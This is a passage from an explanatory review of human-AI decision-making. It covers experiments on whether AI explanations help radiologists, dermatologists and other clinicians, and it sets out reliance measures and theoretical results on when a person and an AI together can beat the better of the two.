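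Part of the reason was that feedback also made people overreact. Some moved past the AI's estimate, which gives a weight above 1, and others moved away from it, which gives a negative weight. People who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate was better trusted the AI much less on the next couples. Some participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues described similar reactions. One stopped taking the AI's advice after two wrong answers, while another, after getting several reviews wrong, began following it every time. Both learned something about how good the AI was overall, but raising both RAIR and RSR requires telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which neither learned to do.

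The speed-dating result doesn't refute Berger and colleagues. Participants saw only 12 couples, two of them for practice, and whether two people want to meet again depends on much that neither the participant nor the AI can know. People should learn more from feedback when the outcome is closely tied to things they can see, as a sparrow's species is. Many workplace decisions resemble the dating task or provide even poorer feedback. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

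## Do explanations help clinicians?

Most people in the experiments described so far had no training in the task, and clinicians might use explanations differently. A dermatologist who knows the signs of melanoma can compare an AI's reasons with the image. Fok and Weld would expect this to help her. But she needs less help, and may trust her own first impression enough to skip the explanation. Furby and colleagues studied 12 doctors, but all of them saw the AI's concepts, so the study can't show whether seeing the concepts helped.

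### Radiologists and written-out reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, ran a randomized experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. A case consisted of about 55 words on the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group of 24 worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can also process images, in one of three forms:

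- a bare diagnosis, sometimes with a brief rationale that mostly restated the case;
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- a diagnosis with the reasoning written out step by step.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone | Gain over radiologists without AI, in percentage points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
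| List of five | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Written-out reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

In the last column, the lower end of each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and the upper end is for those with a wrong explanation. For the list, "wrong" means the first diagnosis was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues report each group's gain in accuracy but not the accuracy itself, though a range can be calculated from their other figures. With written-out reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists gave the same diagnosis 91% to 94% of the time, so they were right in at least 73% of all cases. They were right in less than 80%, because GPT-4 alone did better than every group. Their gain over radiologists without AI was 12.2 points, so radiologists without AI were right in between about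 60% and 68% of cases.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a bare diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). That is a much larger benefit than Haag's meta-analysis would suggest, but some of it probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, by one case in 20. The advantage remained after adjustment for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right (p = 0.016). A stricter analysis kept only the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in all three formats, apparently eight of the 20. On those, radiologists were right 94% of the time with the reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with the bare diagnosis and 78% without advice. The reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but eight cases are few, and the excluded ones may be those where the format mattered most.

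Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. The difference was clearer for correct diagnoses, which they adopted 91% to 94% of the time with the reasoning and 81% to 90% with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning seems to have reduced underreliance without much changing overreliance.

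The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, the right diagnosis was second. Xu and colleagues had also found that people favored the first of two suggestions. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. However, GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, and some may have been more convincing than others.

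The groups were small, and 42 of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part didn't finish. If more dropped out of one group than another, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

Short written cases like these, called vignettes, also leave out much of a radiologist's work, such as scrolling through the whole scan, reading the patient's record and calling the doctor who ordered the scan. The researchers chose the 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, leaving out those they considered too easy or too hard. GPT-4 was wrong on at least a fifth of the 20, and radiologists might be less alert when using a system that rarely errs. A single online session also can't show whether they would lose skill by using such a system. The study used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, which is far behind current models.

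### Heatmaps that should have exposed a biased model

An explanation should be most useful when it reveals that a model is using an irrelevant cue. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician saw two vignettes without AI and then six with it, according to *The Hospitalist*. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used.

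The model was deliberately biased in three of the six vignettes, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia.

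Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and the difference between the two drops wasn't statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious faults.

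These heatmaps showed the kind of gross errors that Fok and Weld thought an explanation could sometimes expose, yet most of the harm remained. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output but not what the model detected there, so a clinician who sees a highlighted bone still has to work out that the model is estimating the patient's age.

A system could hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with three conditions. Where the AI's predictions were wrong, seeing them lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of those predictions, which restored part of the lost accuracy.

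But clinicians who saw this message failed to give needed treatment significantly more often than they had without AI. Perhaps some assumed that a patient didn't have a disease if the model's output didn't mention it, although the instructions had warned them against this. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more dangerous for these patients than overtreatment.

The result is a problem for deferral because simulations of deferral usually assume that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI. The method for choosing which predictions to hide was also unrealistically good, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones.

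### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

A doctor may learn more from named concepts than from a heatmap. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a concept bottleneck model from the signs that dermatologists use to tell melanomas from ordinary moles. These signs include "grey patterns" and "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". The model diagnosed melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma signs, and its explanation named the signs and outlined them on the image.

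In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Accuracy here is the average of two percentages, the share of melanomas and the share of moles that clinicians classified correctly.

| | Alone | With the AI's diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
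| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's by about 18%, and both effects were highly significant. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.34), so nearly all the improvement in accuracy came from seeing the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. Agreement with the AI rose significantly overall. It rose more when the AI was wrong, though that increase could be due to chance. Clinicians also trusted the AI's uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones, even though the explanations showed how certain it was.

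Clinicians often disagreed about when their profession's own terms apply. Chanda and colleagues compared the signs that clinicians and the model selected for the same image, scoring overlap from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model. A dermatologist who disagrees with a sign the model lists therefore can't be sure that the model made a mistake.

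Explanations improved accuracy in the follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. They were right 79.9% of the time when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013), a gain of less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Chanda and colleagues suggest that explanations helped this time because the model was more accurate, the dermatologists had no other ratings to fill in, and the screen showed only the explanation the model was most confident in.

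The dermatologists saw the same images in both rounds, and the explanations always came in the second. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the images they have seen, but practice or a second look could also have helped. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the bare diagnosis twice, so it is unclear how much.

Explanations had a similar effect on decisions about insulin doses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the doses chosen by eight clinicians with those of an expert panel. The average difference was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 when clinicians saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't statistically significant, but the clinicians' average confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without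 AI to 7.8 with the AI's dose and 8.5 with the explanation.

He and colleagues had adjusted the method that generated the explanations until the explanations fitted medical knowledge, while leaving the model that calculated the doses unchanged. That makes an explanation more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model. The content of the explanations did matter to the clinicians. When the researchers secretly substituted scrambled explanations in ten cases, the AI's benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior doctors. Their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became.

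The format of an explanation can also change trust without changing accuracy. In Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions using AI explanations presented as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The practitioners trusted the highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. There was little room for accuracy to differ between formats, since they were right more than 95% of the time even with the less reliable AI.

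### What the studies of medical imaging compared

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that directly measured trust or confidence, 24 found an increase. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic performance, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

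The count of 23 doesn't show that explanations improve diagnosis, because the review accepts two different baselines. Some studies compared explained advice with the AI's answer alone, and others with no AI at all. In the latter, the answer itself could have produced the whole improvement. The review describes three studies that did add explanations to an AI's answer:

| Study | Clinicians | Effect of adding the explanation |
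|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues (2024), brain tumors | 35 neurosurgeons | Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.5%, not significant |
| Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), breast cancer | 28 clinicians | More detailed explanations lowered accuracy |
| Natali and colleagues (2023), orthopedic images | 16 orthopedists | No improvement |

None of the three studies found a significant benefit from explanations. Yet Ud Din and colleagues cite the study by Jin and colleagues as an example of a positive effect, because the neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 88.5% of the time with an AI's answer and an explanation of it. Most of that gain came from the answer rather than the explanation. Of the changes the neurosurgeons made to their decisions after seeing the explanation, 31% were for the worse.

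All three studies used heatmaps or similar markings on the image. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues say they think explanations that use examices or concepts are more promising, but much of their evidence is about opinions. The main study they cite on examples measured trust and satisfaction, and its 118 participants weren't medical experts. In the main study they cite on concepts, 46 clinicians rated how useful the explanations of fetal ultrasound scans were. The review includes neither of the melanoma studies, which tested whether concepts improve diagnosis.

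Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Explanations helped in two, made matters worse in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one. The two studies where they helped used designs meant to make doctors think, one of which presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller proposes. These studies had only 10 and 16 participants. Small samples are typical of the field, with a median of ten clinicians per study, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias.

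Clinicians may not look at an explanation when they need it most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors examined a mannequin and prescribed treatment for six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. An AI gave them advice, which was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

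Evidence from real patients is scarce and inconsistent. In one hospital, 45 emergency physicians received an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, with heatmaps, but didn't change their diagnoses. A study at three centers found that an AI with explanations helped doctors grade the narrowing of neck arteries more accurately.

### When the AI is far ahead of the doctor

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, far outscored generalist physicians in a study published in *Science*. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Specialists would probably have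 done better than generalists on the hard cases, and a simulation omits much of what a doctor learns from examining a patient. Even so, the gap is much larger than any effect of an explanation in the studies above.

When the gap is this wide, outperforming unaided doctors is a very low standard. A physician could more than double her score on the hard cases just by copying the AI. Researchers also need to compare physicians who see an explanation with those who see only the AI's answer, and to compare both groups with the AI alone.

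A physician reviewing the AI's answers would find it hard to score higher than the AI alone. If she overruled 5% of its correct answers on the hard cases, her score would fall about four percentage points below the AI's, and she would have to correct about a quarter of its wrong answers to make up the difference. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning overruled 6% to 9% of its correct diagnoses.

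## When can a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

A person who reviews an AI's answers does better than the AI only if she corrects more of them than she spoils. The volunteer with the 100 sparrows, who is right on 70 alone while the AI is right on 80, shows how hard that is. They share 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones. On the other 38 birds, she is right on 14 and the AI on 24. If she leaves every shared answer alone, her result depends on those 38:

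team score = 56 + 14 × RSR + 24 × RAIR.

RSR is how often she rightly keeps her own answer, and RAIR is how often she rightly switches to the AI's.

| RSR | RAIR | Team score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 79.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 94 |

To beat the AI, the score must exceed 80. Subtracting 56 from both sides leaves 14 × RSR + 24 × RAIR > 24, which is the same as

14 × RSR > 24 × (1 − RAIR).

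The left side counts the birds on which she rightly overrules the AI, and the right side counts those on which she wrongly overrules it. So she has to be right more than half the time when she overrules it. If she picked those cases at random, she would be right in 14 of 38, or 37%.

When an AI scores higher than a person working alone, the person could improve their score just by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore asks why a person should be involved at all in such cases, aside from ethical and legal reasons.

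People who resist advice can make complementarity impossible. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, RAIR was 38.9% even with highlighted words. At that rate, the volunteer would wrongly overrule the AI on 14.7 birds, more than she could make up for by keeping all 14 of her own right answers.

A more accurate AI is also harder to beat. With an RSR of 50%, the volunteer needs a RAIR above 71% to beat an AI that is right on 80 birds. If the AI were right on 95 and its errors were unrelated to hers, on average she alone would be right on 3.5 birds and the AI alone on 28.5. With the same RSR, she would then need a RAIR above 94%.

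### Reliance patterns in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues extend this way of tracking decisions to any task with two possible answers. They call the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer "reliance patterns", and write each as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table shows them for the volunteer with an RSR of 0.5 and a RAIR of 0.9.

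| Pattern | Name | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Beneficial reliance | 56 |
| 110 | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| 101 | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
| 100 | Detrimental over-reliance | 7 |
| 011 | Beneficial over-reliance | 21.6 |
| 010 | Detrimental self-reliance | 2.4 |
| 001 | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| 000 | Detrimental reliance | 6 |

They then define two conditions:

- **Human Correction:** 101 is more common than 010. When the person overrules the AI, she is usually right.
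- **Algorithmic Correction:** 011 is more common than 100. When she switches to the AI's answer, the AI is usually right.

If the team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, complementarity occurs exactly when Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction both hold. Human Correction is the inequality derived above, and the volunteer meets it with 7 birds against 2.4. When the AI is more accurate than the person, Human Correction is enough, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person. When the person is more accurate, Algorithmic Correction is enough.

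People sometimes abandon an answer that the AI also gave. This causes a net loss of correct answers equal to the number of 110 cases minus the number of 001 cases. Complementarity requires both 101 − 010 and 011 − 100 to exceed that loss.

A person can follow good advice and reject bad advice more than half the time and still not achieve complementarity. For example, with RSR and RAIR both at 0.55, the volunteer scores 76.9, which is still below the AI's score.

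Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then made a final decision. The RAIR and RSR values below are calculated from their published counts.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | RAIR | RSR | AI rightly / wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 202 / 238 |
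| Heart recordings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 71 / 102 |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 410 / 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 336 / 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 494 / 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 45 / 9 |

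Only the last three studies show complementarity, and they are also the only ones where clinicians were right more often than wrong when they overruled the AI. This doesn't test the theory, because the conditions follow from the definitions and no data could contradict them. The conditions are useful for showing where a team made its errors.

In the four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the main problem was that the clinicians relied on it too little. They accepted only 16% to 41% of the AI's corrections of their mistakes. In the study of small-bowel lesions, they would have overtaken the AI by accepting 22 of the 350 correct AI diagnoses they rejected. Campagner and colleagues see a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit that explanation less well, because when the AI was wrong and the clinicians had been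 right, the clinicians kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time.

The AI's lead in these four studies was also modest, at 3 to 11 percentage points. A much stronger AI may well make people less vigilant, but these studies didn't test one. The sparrow example shows that complementarity becomes harder as the AI improves, even if people's behavior doesn't change.

### When no rule can help

The volunteer can win disagreements only if she has some way to tell which ones to win. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, analyze this by dividing cases into kinds. They assume that the team's error rate on each kind depends only on the person's and the AI's error rates on that kind, and lies between them.

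Suppose 50 of the sparrows differ only in fine details of plumage, and grass partly hides the other 50. The table shows how many birds the person and the AI each identify correctly.

| | Person | AI | AI decides on fine details, person on hidden birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details | 32 | 48 | 48 |
| Partly hidden | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| **Total** | **70** | **80** | **86** |

Donahue and colleagues prove that complementarity is impossible under their assumptions in any of these situations:

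- The person's error rate is the same on every kind of case, and so is the AI's. If they got 35 and 40 right in each half, the kind of photograph would be no guide to whom to trust.
- One of them is at least as good as the other on every kind.
- The person gives the AI the same weight on every kind. If the volunteer adopted its answer for a random half of the birds in each group, she could expect 75 right answers. Any other fixed share would also leave her between 70 and 80.

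What she needs is to trust herself more where the AI is weak compared with her. Let w be the weight she gives her own judgment on a kind of case, h and a her error rate and the AI's there, and H and A their averages over all cases. The team's improvement on the AI is then

Cov(w, a − h) − (H − A) × average of w.

The covariance, Cov, is high when w and the AI's disadvantage rise together. In the table, w is 0 for fine details and 1 for hidden birds, which gives a covariance of 0.11. The second term is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. The difference is 0.06, which corresponds to the six-bird gap between 86 and 80.

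A person and an AI can together beat the better of the two even if both do worse on the same kinds of case, such as blurred photographs, as long as the gap in their performance changes enough from one kind of case to another.

Under the same assumptions, a team that achieves complementarity can't improve on the unaided person for every kind of case. If it did, the AI alone would also have to beat the person on every kind, which would make complementarity impossible. In an example by Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease. The average error is 0.75 grades for doctors alone, 0.50 for the AI alone and 0.45 for the two together. But for half of the patients, the error rises from 0.35 with doctors alone to 0.46 with the team. This raises a fairness problem if the kinds of case coincide with groups of people, such as men and women, because one group may get worse decisions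 than it would without the AI.

The assumption that the team's error lies between the person's and the AI's can fail for numerical estimates. If a house is worth $200,000 and the person estimates $180,000 while the AI estimates $220,000, their average is exactly right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) shows that combining numerical estimates in this way can beat even a perfect choice between them. It also proves that complementarity is impossible when the team merely chooses between the person's answer and the AI's, but its standard is stricter than usual, because the team has to beat whichever of the two is better in each single case. In the sparrow example that means exceeding 94 rather than 80, so the result doesn't rule out a score of 84.6.

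### Why confidence can't always settle disagreements

When a person and an AI disagree, trusting whoever is more confident can fail, even if both judge their own confidence perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* for a fixed rule that chooses between two possible answers using only calibrated probabilities from both parties. Any such rule will do worse than both parties on some sets of cases, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

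Here is an invented set of 15 sparrow photographs on which this happens.

| Photographs | True species | AI's probability of Savannah | Person's probability of Savannah | Answer of the more confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Savannah | 60% | 30% | Le Conte's |
| 3 | Savannah | 30% | 60% | Le Conte's |
| 2 | Le Conte's | 60% | 60% | Savannah |
| 7 | Le Conte's | 30% | 30% | Le Conte's |

The AI gives five photographs a 60% probability of showing a Savannah sparrow, and three of them do. It gives the other ten a 30% probability, and three of those do, so it is perfectly calibrated. The person is also perfectly calibrated, and both the AI and the person are right on 10 of the 15 photographs. But choosing the more confident answer for each photograph gets only seven right, as does averaging their probabilities. Calibration describes each party's overall reliability, which can differ from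 its reliability when the other disagrees.

Someone with records of such cases would notice that the bird is a Savannah whenever the two disagree and a Le Conte's whenever they agree. That rule gets all 15 right. Methods that learn when to defer also use joint records, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also has an exception for certainty. A calibrated party is always right when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, so a team can let one party decide and the other overrule only obvious mistakes. Guarantees are also possible when the parties' predictions are independent, but developers can't generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently.

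Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as covering rules that use only overall accuracy. It is stronger than that, because the rule can use both probabilities for every case. But the theorem excludes only a guarantee, so a particular rule may still work well in a particular hospital. A doctor who looks at the scan also has more information than the two probabilities.

### Why it matters whether errors coincide

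A person can correct the AI only where she is right and it is wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls these cases the "opportunity" and the reverse cases the "risk". How many there are depends on the two accuracies and on the covariance of the errors, which measures how much more often the two err together than they would by chance:

opportunity = (person's accuracy × AI's error rate) − covariance.

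If the volunteer's errors are independent of the AI's, her opportunity is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14, or 14 birds. The next table keeps her accuracy at 70% and the AI's at 80% but varies how often both are wrong. Its last column uses an RSR of 0.5 and a RAIR of 0.9.

| Neither right | Only person right | Only AI right | Both right | Perfect choice | Realistic choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 87.0 |
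| 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 94 | 84.6 |
| 12 | 8 | 18 | 62 | 88 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 | 80 | 79.0 |

In the bottom row, the person is wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, so no explanation or interface could help the pair beat the AI by choosing between their answers.

For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and several image classifiers sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear and oven. They used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence of two people, two machines, or one of each. The model estimated the underlying correlation between judgments at about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines, and only about 0.4 for a person and a machine.

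Combining the judgments of two equally good judges multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The gain is about 8% when ρ is 0.7 and 20% when it is 0.4. A machine can therefore be a better partner for a person than a more accurate second person, if the machine's errors are less correlated with the first person's. This advantage disappears when one partner is much better than the other, so mixed pairs beat both two people and two machines only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences.

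Steyvers and colleagues tested complementarity under favorable conditions. They compared human-AI pairs with other pairs instead of with the better individual, and a statistical model made every final decision. A person who sees an AI's answer has to weigh it herself, and the experiments on overreliance show that this is difficult.

The classifiers were also of an older kind. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, strongly for forecasts of future events and more modestly for predictions of the results of social-science experiments. It tried to reduce the correlation with prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, argue against the human view or rely on different information. Some prompts did so, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and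 task. The paper's robust form of complementarity requires a negative correlation, though the usual form does not, as the third row of the table shows. Even in the usual form, the potential gain shrinks as the errors overlap more.

Overlap also affects how people should interpret agreement. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After one alarm, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the two work from independent evidence, a second alarm raises it to 83.1%. But if the AI has only reread the X-ray the doctor already interpreted, its alarm may add almost nothing, leaving the chance near 6.5%. A doctor who treats that alarm as independent confirmation commits what economists call correlation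 neglect.

Amin and colleagues show that, for common ways of scoring predictions,

gain from seeing the AI's advice = value of its new information − cost of misusing it.

They then model people who know how accurate they and the AI are but ignore the overlap. When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps these people. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, while with a stronger one, the person and AI together beat either alone. When overlap is high, seeing the advice is never the best option. At every level of overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone, unless people learn to use its advice better. The model has not been fitted to real decisions, but it suggests that choosing an assistant by accuracy alone is risky, because a more accurate AI may mostly repeat what its user already knows.

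### Measuring what each side knows

To find out whether an AI would be a useful partner, developers can estimate how much its predictions add to people's existing decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the added value of information V, given decisions D, as

R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the best average score anyone could achieve with that information. D can be the person's decisions and V the AI's, or the other way around.

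In the sparrow example, suppose the volunteer and the AI are each as accurate on one species as on the other. Someone who knows only their two answers can do no better than always follow the AI, which gets 80 birds right. The volunteer's answers therefore add nothing to the AI's, even though she is right on 14 birds that the AI gets wrong. Now suppose she also says when she is sure. If she is sure in 12 of the 38 disagreements and right in nine of those 12, following her on the 12 and the AI on the rest gives 86 right answers, so her answers and confidence together add six.

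Confidence ratings helped in practice too. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, adding people's ratings raised the accuracy of mixed pairs on the most distorted pictures from 73.8% to 74.8%. When the machine's confidence was missing, the ratings raised accuracy from 67.4% to 70.1%.

To estimate added value from real data, Guo and colleagues train one model to predict the outcome from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the new information. They use each model's predictions to choose the best action in every case. The difference in average score is an upper limit on what a person could gain from the new information, and people may fall far short of it. In data on detecting deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments people made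 with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so they missed more than half of the value in the AI's predictions.

The method can also show which features to explain. The presence of a flickering face added more to people's judgments than to the AI's, which suggests that people overlooked it. SHAP, a common type of explanation, divides a prediction among the features that produced it. Guo and colleagues adapted it to divide the prediction's added value instead, so it highlights the features through which the AI contributes information people don't already use.

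The researchers tested this with 421 people who estimated the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI. They disguised two features, the year of remodeling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used these features, which gave it information people could hardly use themselves. The other used only the four features people understood. The two AIs were about equally accurate. The table shows how far people's average error fell with the AI's help, in percentage points of the house price.

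| Explanation | AI with extra information | AI without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with added value highlighted | 6.94 | 5.31 |

Highlighting helped by about one percentage point when the AI had extra information. With the other AI, people improved less with highlighting than without it. Averaged over the three kinds of explanation, people improved by 6.24 points with the AI that had extra information and by 5.96 points with the other. This difference was not significant (p = 0.555), so it doesn't support Guo and colleagues' conclusion that the AI with extra information was the better partner.

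Even the benefit of highlighting is less certain than its p-values of 0.01 or lower suggest, because the tests treat each person's 12 estimates as if they came from 12 different people. The researchers also built the extra information into the task, and they measured improvement over people's own first estimates rather than over the AI. The experiment supports a new way of choosing what to explain, but it doesn't show that a person and an AI together can beat the better of the two.

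### Evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues argue that beating both the person and the AI, which has so far served as the goal, should instead count as evidence that the pair is reliable. On their view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis from a doctor using an AI if the doctor and the AI together form a reliable process, one that usually gives medically adequate results. A record of complementarity is evidence of reliability because it indicates that the two correct each other's mistakes. Tests at other hospitals, training for the doctors and monitoring after each software update are also evidence of it.

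A person and an AI can be reliable together without complementarity. If an AI never made a mistake, a doctor who always followed it would be perfectly reliable too, but the two could never outperform the AI. Ferrario and colleagues call this a degenerate case, but a similar problem arises when the AI makes some mistakes. The volunteer would struggle to beat an AI that is right on 95 birds out of 100. Complementarity also does not guarantee reliability, since two poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still often be wrong.

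Researchers can establish that a person and an AI together beat the better of the two only after they know the right answers. A doctor can't use that finding to decide whether to follow the AI on a particular patient, and the gain may not last if the software or the patients change. Results can also get worse for some groups even when they improve on average.

A gain may also cost more than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

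net gain = gain over the better of the two − λ × cost,

where λ is the smallest improvement an institution would accept for each unit of cost. With a score of 84.6, the volunteer gains 4.6 birds over the AI. If she spends an extra minute on each of the 38 disagreements, that is about 0.12 birds per minute. A birdwatching club might think this worthwhile, while a laboratory with thousands of photographs might not. In one of the paper's examples, a forensic examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree, and every further round of checking delays court cases for little benefit.

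Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, because organizations would then optimize a relative measure and neglect the rest of the process. They would rather regulators required monitoring, incident reports and new tests after updates. These are closer to what a patient needs to know than a comparison of the team with its members. But their account doesn't specify how to weigh a strong record of complementarity against, say, weak monitoring, so two regulators could accept it and still disagree about the same hospital.
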